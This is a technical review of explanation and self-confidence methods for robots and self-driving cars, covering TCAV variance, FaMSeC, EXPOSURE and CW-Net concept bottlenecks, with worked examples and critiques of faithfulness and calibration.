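Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, or a standard deviation above 0.5. The entry 0.42 ± 0.49 is almost at that limit, so it describes votes that are close to coin flips. One entry in Sagar and colleagues' full results, 0.28 ± 0.73, has a standard deviation above the maximum and must be an error.

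The spread also adds less information than it seems to, because an operator could have predicted it from the score. If a share m of yes-or-no votes is positive, their standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). For scores of 0.42, 0.64 and 0.87, this formula gives 0.49, 0.48 and 0.34, and the reported spreads are 0.49, 0.47 and 0.32. Most of the other entries are similarly close.

The likely reason is that the votes combine different directions with different test images. Suppose the direction of "dark" is known exactly, and darkness makes the robot more likely to stop in half the images and less likely to stop in the other half. The score would be 0.5 with a spread of 0.5, although nothing about the explanation is uncertain. Schnoor and colleagues warn more generally that variation across inputs does not measure the uncertainty of a concept's direction.

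Collecting more example images does not always make a TCAV score more reliable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) show that the variance of the concept's direction falls in proportion to 1/N for N random contrast images, but the TCAV score may not improve with it. They describe how an engineer might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. If a concept has almost no effect on an image, a tiny change in direction can turn a "yes" into a "no", however many examples the engineer has collected. Averaging several independent runs reduces the variance, but each run needs its own examples.

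Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a probability. They divide the concept's estimated effect on an image by its standard error, and convert this ratio into the probability that the true effect is positive. If the estimated effect is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, the ratio is 0.5 and the probability is 0.69. If another set of examples gives −0.01 with the same standard error, the probability falls to 0.40, whereas TCAV would have switched from 1 to 0. Strong evidence still produces a clear answer. With a standard error of 0.005, the same effect of 0.02 would have a probability above 0.99.

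For one image, the probability that the concept raised the output is 0.69, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either direction. An operator could read this number more directly than a score of 0.42 ± 0.49. Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds, so it is still unknown how much the method would change the results for a JetBot or a robot arm.

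## The view that operators need the system's confidence in its decision

An error range around "vehicle ahead" shows how much the explanation might change on another run. But the operator has to decide whether to let the robot proceed or stop it, and some researchers start from that decision. They want the display to report how likely the system is to succeed and what could make it fail, and they treat this account of the system's uncertainty as the explanation itself.

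*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a user study with a display of this kind, for robots controlled by large models that can attempt many different tasks. Before a robot tried to put a Coke can in a basket, an information box showed an estimated success rate of 60%. It also showed that the robot might drop the can and miss the basket, and that it had succeeded 7 times out of 10 at moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot. This information could help someone decide whether to clear the counter first or move the can by hand, even though it doesn't explain why the robot would grip the can in a particular way.

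### Why the chance of success matters to an operator

In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, McGinley and Ahmed describe a task in which a supervisor decides whether to dispatch a delivery truck that a bandit may intercept. A successful delivery earns 1 point, a captured truck loses 1 point, and keeping the truck back loses 0.25. If p is the chance of success, dispatching the truck earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. The supervisor should dispatch it when this is greater than −0.25, or when p is above 0.375. If p is correct, the supervisor doesn't need to know how the truck plans its route.

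Supervisors can't easily estimate p themselves. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2025) that people judge each other's abilities from a few observations, but that this skill does not transfer to machines, which succeed and fail in unfamiliar ways. They add that most explanation methods assume the system can already do the task, whereas the supervisor must decide whether to assign it the task at all. In an earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), the same group treats the details of how a system would carry out a task as a follow-up question, for users who want to know why it can or cannot succeed.

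The supervisor can also check a prediction of success more easily than a stated reason, because they can see whether the truck arrived but not what caused it to turn left.

### The five factors of FaMSeC

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is the most developed version of this idea. It applies to planning agents, which use a model of the world to choose their actions. In its main version, the model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The agent's planning method, or solver, uses the model to find a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state.

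Israelsen and colleagues' running example is a truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang. FaMSeC assesses five factors before the truck leaves:

| Factor | What it assesses | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the task given to the planner is the one the supervisor wanted | The rewards favour speed, but the supervisor wanted safety |
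| Model and data validity | Whether the model matches the world | The gang is faster than the model assumes |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning method finds a good enough policy | The truck's computer has too little time to plan |
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the supervisor's standard | Every route passes close to the gang |
| Historical performance | What past attempts at similar tasks suggest | Earlier deliveries on these roads failed |

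The group has worked out detailed calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality, but the other factors are harder. A truck could test its model by comparing predictions with records of past trips, but it has no such records before its first trip on a new road network. For user intent, Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can establish whether a model includes everything the supervisor cares about. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking*, a paper from outside the group, similarly criticizes the lack of a systematic method for identifying all the factors and assessing them accurately.

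### How FaMSeC assesses outcomes

To assess outcomes, the agent simulates its policy many times in its own model and records the total reward z of each run. Each simulation covers the whole task, so the results include uncertainty that accumulates over many steps. The supervisor, or someone acting for the supervisor, sets a minimum acceptable reward z*. Two averages over all the runs then summarise the results:

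UPM = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as zero

LPM = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as zero

UPM stands for upper partial moment and LPM for lower partial moment. They measure the average surplus above the standard and the average shortfall below it. The outcome score combines them:

I_O = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The score is 1 if no run falls short, −1 if no run exceeds the standard, and 0 if surplus and shortfall balance. Israelsen and colleagues took these measures from finance, where analysts use them to compare possible gains and losses. They chose these measures partly because people tend to judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point and to weigh the two differently.

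The following distribution is invented. Suppose the truck earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 100 for each step on the road and loses 1,000 if the gang catches it. The simulations give three results:

| Result | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 4 steps | 0.5 | 600 |
| Arrives after 8 steps | 0.3 | 200 |
| Caught after 5 steps | 0.2 | −1,500 |

With a minimum acceptable reward of 0, the UPM is 0.5 × 600 + 0.3 × 200 = 360, and the LPM is 0.2 × 1,500 = 300. The outcome score is 60/660, or about 0.09.

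Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, turn this score into words. Scores below −0.75 are "very bad", those from −0.75 to −0.25 "bad", those up to 0.25 "fair", those up to 0.75 "good" and higher ones "very good". The operator then reads a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The truck's score would produce the word "fair", but the word changes with the standard:

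| Minimum reward | Meaning for the truck | UPM | LPM | Score | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | Arrive within 15 steps | 760 | 200 | 0.58 | Good |
| 0 | Arrive within 10 steps | 360 | 300 | 0.09 | Fair |
| 300 | Arrive within 7 steps | 150 | 390 | −0.44 | Bad |

Every row has the same roads, gang and policy. An operator who sees only the word cannot tell which standard produced it. Conlon and colleagues fixed the standard at 0 in their study, and the sentence did not mention that standard.

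"Fair" could also mislead the operator about the chance of success. Conlon and colleagues define "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. The truck meets the standard of 0 in 80% of runs but still gets "fair", because the score accounts for how bad a capture would be. Another version of the score, which uses the Omega ratio, counts only the probabilities. It would give the truck (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, which is "good".

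The reward for a capture is often arbitrary, so Conlon and others developed another version that only ranks the outcomes. Suppose capture has rank 1, slow arrival rank 2 and fast arrival rank 3, and the supervisor requires at least rank 2. Slow arrival counts as one point above the standard, fast arrival as two points above, and capture as one point below. The upper sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 and the lower sum is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The score is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, which is also "good".

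Israelsen and colleagues developed the reward-based score because a policy's average reward doesn't show the spread of outcomes. But UPM minus LPM always equals the average reward minus the standard, so the score is positive exactly when the average reward exceeds the standard. The spread affects only the score's size. Very different risks can also get the same score. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 points gives a score of 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000. A truck certain to exceed the standard by one point scores 1, the same as a truck certain to exceed it by 1,000.

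### How FaMSeC assesses the planner

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the truck planned badly. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, the truck followed the best possible policy for 10,000 runs, and the gang still caught it in slightly more than half of them. The score was negative because of the roads and the starting positions. In another simulation, the planner stopped before it had settled on a policy, and every run ended with a negative reward. The outcome score of −1 was correct, but a supervisor might have blamed the roads when the truck only needed more time to plan.

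Israelsen and colleagues (2018) compare outcome assessment to an athlete's view of the game, and solver quality to the athlete's ability. A capable athlete may know that the game is nearly lost, while a less capable one may misjudge the chances of winning. The outcome score is therefore trustworthy only if solver quality is good.

Ideally, engineers would compare the truck's policy with the best possible one, but finding that policy is often impractical. They use a trusted planner instead, which can have far more time and computing power than the truck. They run the planner on many training tasks and train a model to predict the rewards it would earn on new ones. Before a delivery, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the simulated rewards with this prediction.

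The comparison approximates each set of rewards by a normal distribution. The truck's planner has mean μ_C and standard deviation σ_C, and the trusted planner has μ_T and σ_T. The Hellinger distance H measures how little the two distributions overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap:

H² = 1 − √(2σ_Cσ_T / (σ_C² + σ_T²)) × exp(−(μ_C − μ_T)² / (4(σ_C² + σ_T²)))

H alone can exaggerate small differences. Two planners with average rewards of 1 and 2 and almost no spread have an H close to 1, even if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000. FaMSeC therefore also uses f, the gap between the two means divided by the range of rewards seen in training. The last two steps are

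M = ±√f × H

I_S = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

M is positive if the truck's planner has the higher mean and negative if it has the lower one. The solver-quality score I_S is 1 if the two planners are equally good, approaches 0 if the truck's planner is much worse, and approaches 2 if it is much better.

These formulas correct two misprints. The 2025 paper subtracts the means in the wrong order, which would give worse planners higher scores. Both papers divide M by 5 instead of multiplying, although they state that the score should level off when M is around 1 or −1. When M = 1, dividing gives a score of only 1.10, whereas multiplying gives 1.99.

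For the invented delivery, the truck's rewards have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 800. Suppose the model predicts a mean of 360 and the same standard deviation for the trusted planner, and that rewards in training covered a range of 3,000. Then H is about 0.13, f is 0.1 and M is about −0.04. The solver-quality score is 0.90, so the truck's planner is only slightly worse than the trusted one. More planning time would probably help little, and the supervisor should look for the cause of the "fair" outcome score in the task.

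The normal approximation fits this case poorly, because the truck's rewards form two separate groups, one for arrivals and one for captures. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be questionable for the delivery task, but report that it often retains enough information.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on planners that looked different numbers of steps ahead. On a network with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as the trusted planner, which looked 9 steps ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead scored very low. A supervisor who had seen the truck do well on the small network could therefore expect too much of it on the large one. But a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83 on the large network. They suggest that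 planners that looked slightly further ahead delayed the truck to avoid capture and lost points for every extra step.

Conlon and colleagues' five verbal bands apply only to outcome assessment. For solver quality, Israelsen and colleagues describe a score of 0.67 as marginally less capable than the trusted planner, and 0.002 as much less capable. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises an experiment with 255 people in which different groups of supervisors saw the outcome assessment score, the solver quality score, both or neither. The scores appeared as points on a rating scale.

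### What limits the confidence, and how to check it

McGinley and Ahmed designed a prototype display for a rover on the moon that shows the operator what limits the rover's confidence, which a word or a rating alone does not. It shows the distribution of simulated rewards with several possible standards marked on it, and connects these to routes on a map. An operator could see, for example, that low confidence comes from several craters near the goal. They proposed a study to test whether this context helps operators keep their trust in the rover when it fails after reporting low confidence.

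The cause can also change during the task. A score calculated before departure becomes outdated if a road closes or the gang behaves unexpectedly. The truck could recalculate its outcome score whenever its observations become very unlikely under its model. This takes less computation than recalculating at every step, but each update still requires many new simulations.

The agent runs all these simulations in its own model. If the gang is faster than the model assumes, the truck may predict an 80% chance of success when the real chance is 50%. For this reason, Israelsen and colleagues distinguish between perceived and actual competency, and recommend checking predictions against results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the truck predicts 0.8 every time and succeeds in 80% of deliveries,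 its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it succeeds in only 50%, the score rises to 0.34.

A good Brier score is evidence that the stated probability of success is accurate, but not that the explanation of what limits it is correct. Suppose the truck fails in 20% of deliveries because of a weak bridge, but its display names the gang as the cause. The predicted 80% chance of success would be correct, and the Brier score would be the same as if the display had named the bridge. But a supervisor who waited for the gang to leave would still send the truck over the weak bridge.

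### How EXPOSURE divides uncertainty

In *EXPOSURE*, Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) identify the observations that make an agent more or less certain. Their method applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The return is the total reward from an action until the end of the task. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expected return is the chance of success.

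Two actions can have the same expected return even when one is risky and the other is safe. The variance of the return measures this risk. EXPOSURE divides the variance into a part that comes from hidden features of the observation and a part that would remain if the agent saw every feature. Farhadyar and colleagues call these observational and inherent uncertainty.

The division follows from the law of total variance. Let G be the return, Q the expected return once every feature is visible, and m the average of Q over everything the hidden features could contain. The visible features and the chosen action stay fixed. The deviation of the return from its average has two components:

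G − m = (G − Q) + (Q − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance of G on the left. On the right are the average of (G − Q)², the average of (Q − m)² and a cross term, twice the average of (G − Q)(Q − m). For any particular contents of the hidden features, Q − m is a fixed number and G − Q averages zero. The cross term therefore disappears, which leaves

Var(G) = Var(Q) + average of Var(G | all features)

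Var(Q) is the observational uncertainty, because Q varies only with the hidden features. The last term is the inherent uncertainty.

For example, suppose one cell of a grid is hidden and is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to the agent:

| Hidden cell | Probability | Chance of success | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Unfavourable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

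The overall chance of success is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The chance of success is always 0.2 away from this average, so the observational part is 0.2² = 0.04. The inherent part is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, which accounts for the rest. An operator who sent a drone to look at the cell would remove only about a fifth of the variance on average.

Looking at the cell may increase the total variance. If the cell is favourable, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.09. If it is unfavourable, the variance rises to 0.25, because the two outcomes are now equally likely. In that case, the observational part still falls from 0.04 to 0, but the inherent part rises from 0.17 to 0.25.

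Designers can sometimes reduce inherent uncertainty. In Minesweeper, the mines stay in place throughout the game, but their positions count as inherent uncertainty because the agent's observation does not include them. A device that detected mines would remove that uncertainty. As with the robot's microphone, whether uncertainty counts as inherent depends on what the designers let the system observe.

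EXPOSURE also uses entropy to measure belief uncertainty, which is how unsure the agent is about the contents of the hidden features. Entropy grows with the number of plausible possibilities. A hidden cell that is equally likely to be red or blue contributes one bit of entropy, but it contributes nothing to the observational part if its colour has no effect on the chance of success.

### Shapley values for certainty

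When there are several features, EXPOSURE starts with all of them hidden and uses Shapley values, as SHAP does, to divide the reduction in uncertainty among them as they are revealed. A feature's value is positive if seeing it made the agent more certain and negative if seeing it made the agent less certain.

Suppose two cells, A and B, are each equally likely to be clear or blocked. The chance of success is 0.9 if both are clear and 0.5 otherwise. With both cells hidden, the observational uncertainty is 0.03. On the actual board, A is blocked and B is clear. Seeing A removes all the observational uncertainty, because the chance of success is then 0.5 whatever B contains. Seeing only B raises the uncertainty to 0.04, because the chance of success then depends entirely on A.

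| Order | Reduction from A | Reduction from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.03 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.035 | −0.005 |

The values add up to 0.03, the observational uncertainty at the start. They show how each observation contributed to the agent's certainty, including observations it already has. Once every feature is visible, no observational uncertainty remains, and only the inherent uncertainty describes the risk of the next action.

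The calculation needs the agent's predictions for every combination of visible and hidden features. The usual approach trains a separate network to imitate the agent on incomplete observations, so the explanation describes that network rather than the agent. EXPOSURE uses one network both to act and to explain, and trains it on observations with randomly selected features hidden. One part of the network forms a belief about the situation, another predicts the mean and variance of the return, and a third fills in the hidden features. To estimate observational uncertainty, EXPOSURE fills in the hidden features several times and calculates how much the expected return varies between the completed observations.

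### Results in tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper

Farhadyar and colleagues tested EXPOSURE on tic-tac-toe and on a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board with three mines. Both games are closed loops and small enough to compute exact Shapley values. In tic-tac-toe, one opponent moved at random and another usually played perfectly but sometimes made a random move.

They compared EXPOSURE with two other agents. One was a standard agent with a separate imitation network. The other learned from partly hidden boards but had no component that formed a belief about the hidden features. The results are rank correlations with the exact Shapley values, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relationship:

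| Game | Explanation of | EXPOSURE | Agent without belief | Imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | Expected return | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| | Inherent uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | Expected return | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Inherent uncertainty | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Minesweeper | Expected return | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| | Inherent uncertainty | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

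For observational uncertainty, EXPOSURE's correlation was 0.64 against the random opponent, compared with 0.43 for the agent without belief and 0.53 for the imitation network. Against the strong opponent, the correlations were 0.42, 0.23 and 0.18, respectively. EXPOSURE was also the most accurate in Minesweeper. Only EXPOSURE could explain belief uncertainty, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.56 in tic-tac-toe and 0.59 in Minesweeper.

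The explanations did not make the agent play worse. Against the strong opponent, EXPOSURE won 8.8% of games, compared with 9.5% for the agent without belief and 8.4% for the standard agent. Even an optimal player would win only 9.8%, because good play by both sides leads to a draw. In Minesweeper, EXPOSURE won 75.5% of games, compared with 49.5% for the agent without belief, while an optimal player would win 87.9%.

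A robot's observations are much larger than these game boards. Tic-tac-toe has nine cells, which gives 512 combinations of visible and hidden cells, and the Minesweeper board has 65,536 combinations. An image with 100 patches has about 10³⁰. Farhadyar and colleagues state that larger problems will need faster approximations and tests of faithfulness that do not depend on exact values. Their experiments did not involve human operators.

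### Explaining uncertainty and measuring the uncertainty of an explanation

The main objection to this view is that an explanation of why a system is unsure may itself be unreliable. In the example with two cells, EXPOSURE might report that cell A contributed 0.035 to the agent's certainty. This explains the uncertainty of the decision, but the explanation is also uncertain, because the figure could be wrong and A might not have contributed at all. EXPOSURE does not put a range around its Shapley values.

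Those values are also estimates. In the example with one hidden cell, the true observational uncertainty is 0.04. If EXPOSURE filled in the cell only five times, all five boards would have the same contents about once in 16 attempts, which would make the estimate zero. An operator could then conclude from the display that the hidden cell does not matter. More samples make this error less likely, as with LIME.

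Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a robot trained only on dry roads drives onto ice. Its network may predict a low variance because braking worked in training. EXPOSURE would divide this low variance among the robot's observations, and the display would not show that the robot had never trained on ice.

They also point out that agreement in rank does not establish calibration. If the exact values for three cells are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and EXPOSURE outputs 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, the rank correlation is 1, but an operator would see only a tenth of the true effect.

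The exact values are also a limited standard. Farhadyar and colleagues calculated those for expected return, observational uncertainty and inherent uncertainty from each agent's own predictions for fully visible boards. The correlations therefore show how well EXPOSURE accounts for the agent's predictions. If the agent underestimates the risk of a move, the exact values contain the same error.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, estimate whether a robot's prediction of success is correct, which gives the operator a measure of doubt about the robot's confidence. Engineers can check this estimate by letting the robot finish the task. A similar measure for EXPOSURE's explanations would have to estimate whether cell A deserves its share of the credit, and finishing the game would not show whether it does.

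## The view that the decision should depend on the explanation itself

An agent that uses EXPOSURE would make the same move even if its explanation were wrong, because the explanation does not affect the choice of move. The same is true of LIME, SHAP and BaTCAVe. Some researchers therefore want to change the system so that its actions depend only on the concepts it reports. If a delivery robot's controller receives only the values of "vehicle ahead" and a few other concepts, a shadow can stop the robot only by changing one of those values. The operator can then be more confident that the stated reason produced the action, and the main remaining doubt is whether the concept values are correct.

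Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Batra, 2026) describes the version that Koh and colleagues published in 2020 for classifying images. The network predicts a set of concepts from the image, and a simple final layer then predicts the label from those concepts alone. An expert can correct a wrong concept value and see how the predicted label changes. Post-hoc explanations do not allow this. If LIME gives the van an importance of 0.40, changing that number to zero has no effect on the robot, but setting "vehicle ahead" to zero in a bottleneck could make the robot drive on.

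The bottleneck also limits the information that can reach the decision. A robot with no concept for ice has no proper way to slow down for it, so engineers might expect such a system to perform worse than an unrestricted one.

*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to driving with a model that uses concepts as visual features to predict control commands. CW-Net, which Kenny and colleagues from MIT and Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026, adds a bottleneck to an already trained planner. They describe their work as the first real-world demonstration of a self-driving car with causally faithful explanations.

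### How CW-Net chooses a path

The planner doesn't work directly with camera images. Separate perception software gives it a symbolic description of the scene, including the map, the route and other road users. The original planner then takes these steps:

1. A trajectory generator proposes several paths that the car could follow.
2. An encoder combines each path with the scene and produces a list of numbers, z.
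3. A reward layer, R, turns z into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving.
4. The car follows the path with the highest score.

The team trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule from examples of good behaviour. CW-Net changes only the third step. It replaces the reward layer with a concept classifier, C, followed by a new reward layer, R′:

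Original planner: r = R(z)

CW-Net: c = C(z), then r′ = R′(c)

The list c has one entry for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The new reward layer receives only c, so the scene can affect the scores only through the concept values.

Kenny and colleagues trained the two new parts together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learned to predict labels for types of driving scenario, while the reward layer learned to prefer the paths that the original planner would have chosen. CW-Net therefore imitates the original planner, but it drives the car itself. According to Zewe, the training data contained 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts. In the team's first preprint, from 2024, CW-Net's driving scores in closed-loop simulation were within 1% of the original planner's.

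In an invented example, a car has three possible paths. The reward is twice the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" plus the value for "close to another vehicle".

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.79 |
| Steer around | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Drive on | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The concept values differ between paths because the classifier takes the scene and the path together as input. Stopping gets the highest value for "approaching stopped vehicle" because human drivers usually stopped in the training scenes with that label. The car stops, and the dashboard shows the values for the selected path as 72% and 35%.

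An engineer can now test whether the first concept caused the stop. If they set its value to 0.30 for every path, the rewards become 0.95, 1.10 and 1.20, and the car drives on. The test needs only the reward layer and a different set of inputs, with no surrogate or random copies.

The decision depends on how the values differ between paths, but the operator can't compare them because the dashboard shows only the selected path. If the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" were 0.72 for all three paths, driving on would have the highest reward, at 2.04. The dashboard would still show 72%, even though this concept would not have affected the choice.

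### Three cases from the road tests

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot, with a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher in the car. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, which the explanations could reveal.

In the first case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took manual control, moved the car away from the parked cars and switched back to self-driving mode. The value fell and the car drove off.

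This problem is typical of a closed loop. The car stayed where it was because of the parked cars, and its view of them could not change until it moved. The explanation suggested a way out that the driver could try immediately.

It is also the weakest of the three cases as evidence for a bottleneck. According to the preprint, the team used a variant of CW-Net here in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the planner, and the concepts do not affect how the car drives. The displayed value was therefore a reading of the planner's internal state, much like a post-hoc explanation. The driver's test supports that reading, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else at the site.

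The second case is the phantom vehicle beside the traffic cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped. When the car stopped again without the cone, its speed and the concept value followed almost the same curves as before. The differences between the curves were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across the tests, the car also tended to slow down when this value rose above 50%.

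Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory but did not test the new one. The evidence for the new theory is the planner's design and the timing of the peak. To test the concept directly, an engineer would have to lower its value and see whether the car drove on, as in the invented example. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why the planner matched an empty road to scenes with a stopped vehicle. They suggest combining it with PW-Net, an earlier method from the same line of work that compares a situation with specific examples.

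The third case involved a cyclist. Before each test, the driver switched to self-driving mode at whatever speed felt safe, which set the car's approach speed. The car always stopped, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver noticed this, they began the tests at lower speeds.

The later analysis supported this caution. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have led to a collision. A rule-based backup system overruled the planner.

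A value below 1% could have had another cause. Kenny and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the training method handled rare concepts badly. More examples could help the classifier detect a rare concept, but the planner would still need an input for cyclists. The driver could see the cyclist and so knew the low value was a problem, but the display did not show which part of the system needed fixing.

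### What a concept percentage means

The percentages come from a classifier that is often wrong. In the preprint, 23% of its detections were correct on average (its precision), and it detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied (its recall). For a concept that applies 30 times, these rates would produce about 23 correct detections and 77 false ones. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31.

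These figures come from the first preprint. Zewe reports that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

Kenny and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful even when a concept value is wrong, as with the phantom vehicle. Faithfulness therefore guarantees little about the road. An operator who reads "approaching stopped vehicle, 80%" learns something about the planner, but can't conclude that there is an 80% chance of a vehicle ahead.

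That would require a calibrated classifier, and the precision reported in the preprint suggests that this one was not calibrated. If a concept counted as detected whenever its value was above 50%, the average confidence of the detections would be more than 50%. Only 23% of them were correct, so the figures would be too high by at least 27 percentage points on average. A different threshold would give a different gap. Engineers could recalibrate the percentages by comparing them with labelled scenes, which is much easier than finding out whether a post-hoc explanation is true.

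Even a calibrated percentage would express confidence in the detection, not in the explanation. In the invented example, the percentage was 72% both when the concept determined the action and when it had no effect. The percentages also aren't each concept's share of the cause, since those in an illustration in the preprint (35%, 72% and 12%) add up to more than 100%.

### Leakage through concept values

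The claim of faithfulness also assumes that a concept value carries only the information in its label, but a graded value can carry more. Suppose the original planner avoids potholes, but CW-Net has no concept for them. Training rewards CW-Net for choosing the same paths as the original planner, and information about the pothole can reach the reward layer only through the concept values. The classifier could therefore learn to output 0.35 for "close to another vehicle" on a path that avoids the pothole and 0.31 on a path that crosses it. This difference would lead the car to avoid the pothole, while the operator would see an unremarkable 35% for a nearby vehicle.

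Researchers call this leakage. It is most likely when the driving objective can adjust both the classifier and the reward layer, as it usually can when engineers train them together. But it can happen even if the classifier learns only from concept labels, because its values may still vary with other features of the scene, and the reward layer can learn to use that variation.

The preprint gives a reason to suspect leakage in CW-Net. Only 23% of the concept detections were correct, yet the new reward layer ranked paths with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95, and driving performance hardly changed. If the planner depended only on the concepts named in the labels, such frequent errors might have harmed its driving more.

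This evidence is indirect. Values of 0.4 for a real stopped vehicle and 0.2 for an empty road would both count as "not detected" at a threshold of 0.5, yet the difference between them is useful information about stopped vehicles. Many of the choices between paths may also be easy. An engineer could test for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer. If the car then drove much worse, its decisions would depend on gradations that the labels do not explain. Those gradations might represent the named concepts or something else, so the engineer would also have to check whether the values could predict unrelated features, such as potholes.

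Percentages can hide some of these gradations. In the preprint's formulas, c is a list of raw scores, which the reward layer uses to score each path and which the system separately converts into percentages. One standard conversion is

percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−c))

A raw score of −5 becomes 0.7% and a score of −8 becomes 0.03%. The operator sees both as "below 1%", but the reward layer receives the raw scores, which are three points apart. A concept that seems inactive on the display could therefore still affect which path the car takes. This could, in principle, have been true of "close to cyclist", although the paths the planner chose in those tests suggest that any effect was not enough to prevent a collision.

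### Actions that start outside the concepts

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and that the system can report which one. The cyclist case in the same article is a counterexample, because the display showed that one reason was missing but not what had applied the brakes. The researchers still count the case as a success for the method because the low value for "close to cyclist" made the driver more cautious.

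A similar gap exists inside the planner. The trajectory generator proposes paths before the concept classifier sees them, and the concepts affect only the choice among those paths. If every proposed path involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concept values are. In a fourth case, which Kenny and colleagues dropped, the car braked because of the trajectory generator, not because of the concept in the explanation.

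The bottleneck therefore guarantees only that the planner's scoring of the available paths depended on the concept values, not that the car stopped because of a particular concept. A display for the delivery robot could cover more of the possible causes by also naming the component that applied the brakes and showing whether any available path would have kept the robot moving. The operator would then know to disregard "vehicle ahead" when the bumper sensor had stopped the robot.

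Zewe quotes Kenny as saying that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". That is accurate for the scoring step, but an operator who supervises the whole car could easily take it as a guarantee about every stop.

### What people learned from the explanations

The preprint reports an online study with 120 people, based on the three road cases. One group saw CW-Net's explanation for each case, and the other saw a generic explanation, so that both had a similar amount to read. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, incorrect belief, for example that the cone had made the car stop. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. Ratings varied more with CW-Net's explanations (a standard deviation of 1.63,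 compared with 0.89), so those explanations did not persuade everyone equally.

The study shows that a specific explanation can make people give up a mistaken belief, but not that the explanation has to be true. Participants who read that the car had detected a stopped vehicle had a reason to doubt the theory about the cone, and they might have doubted it just as much if the display had named a false cause. The dropped case supports this concern, because people who saw the explanation in that case also agreed less with the driver's belief, even though the concept had not caused the braking.

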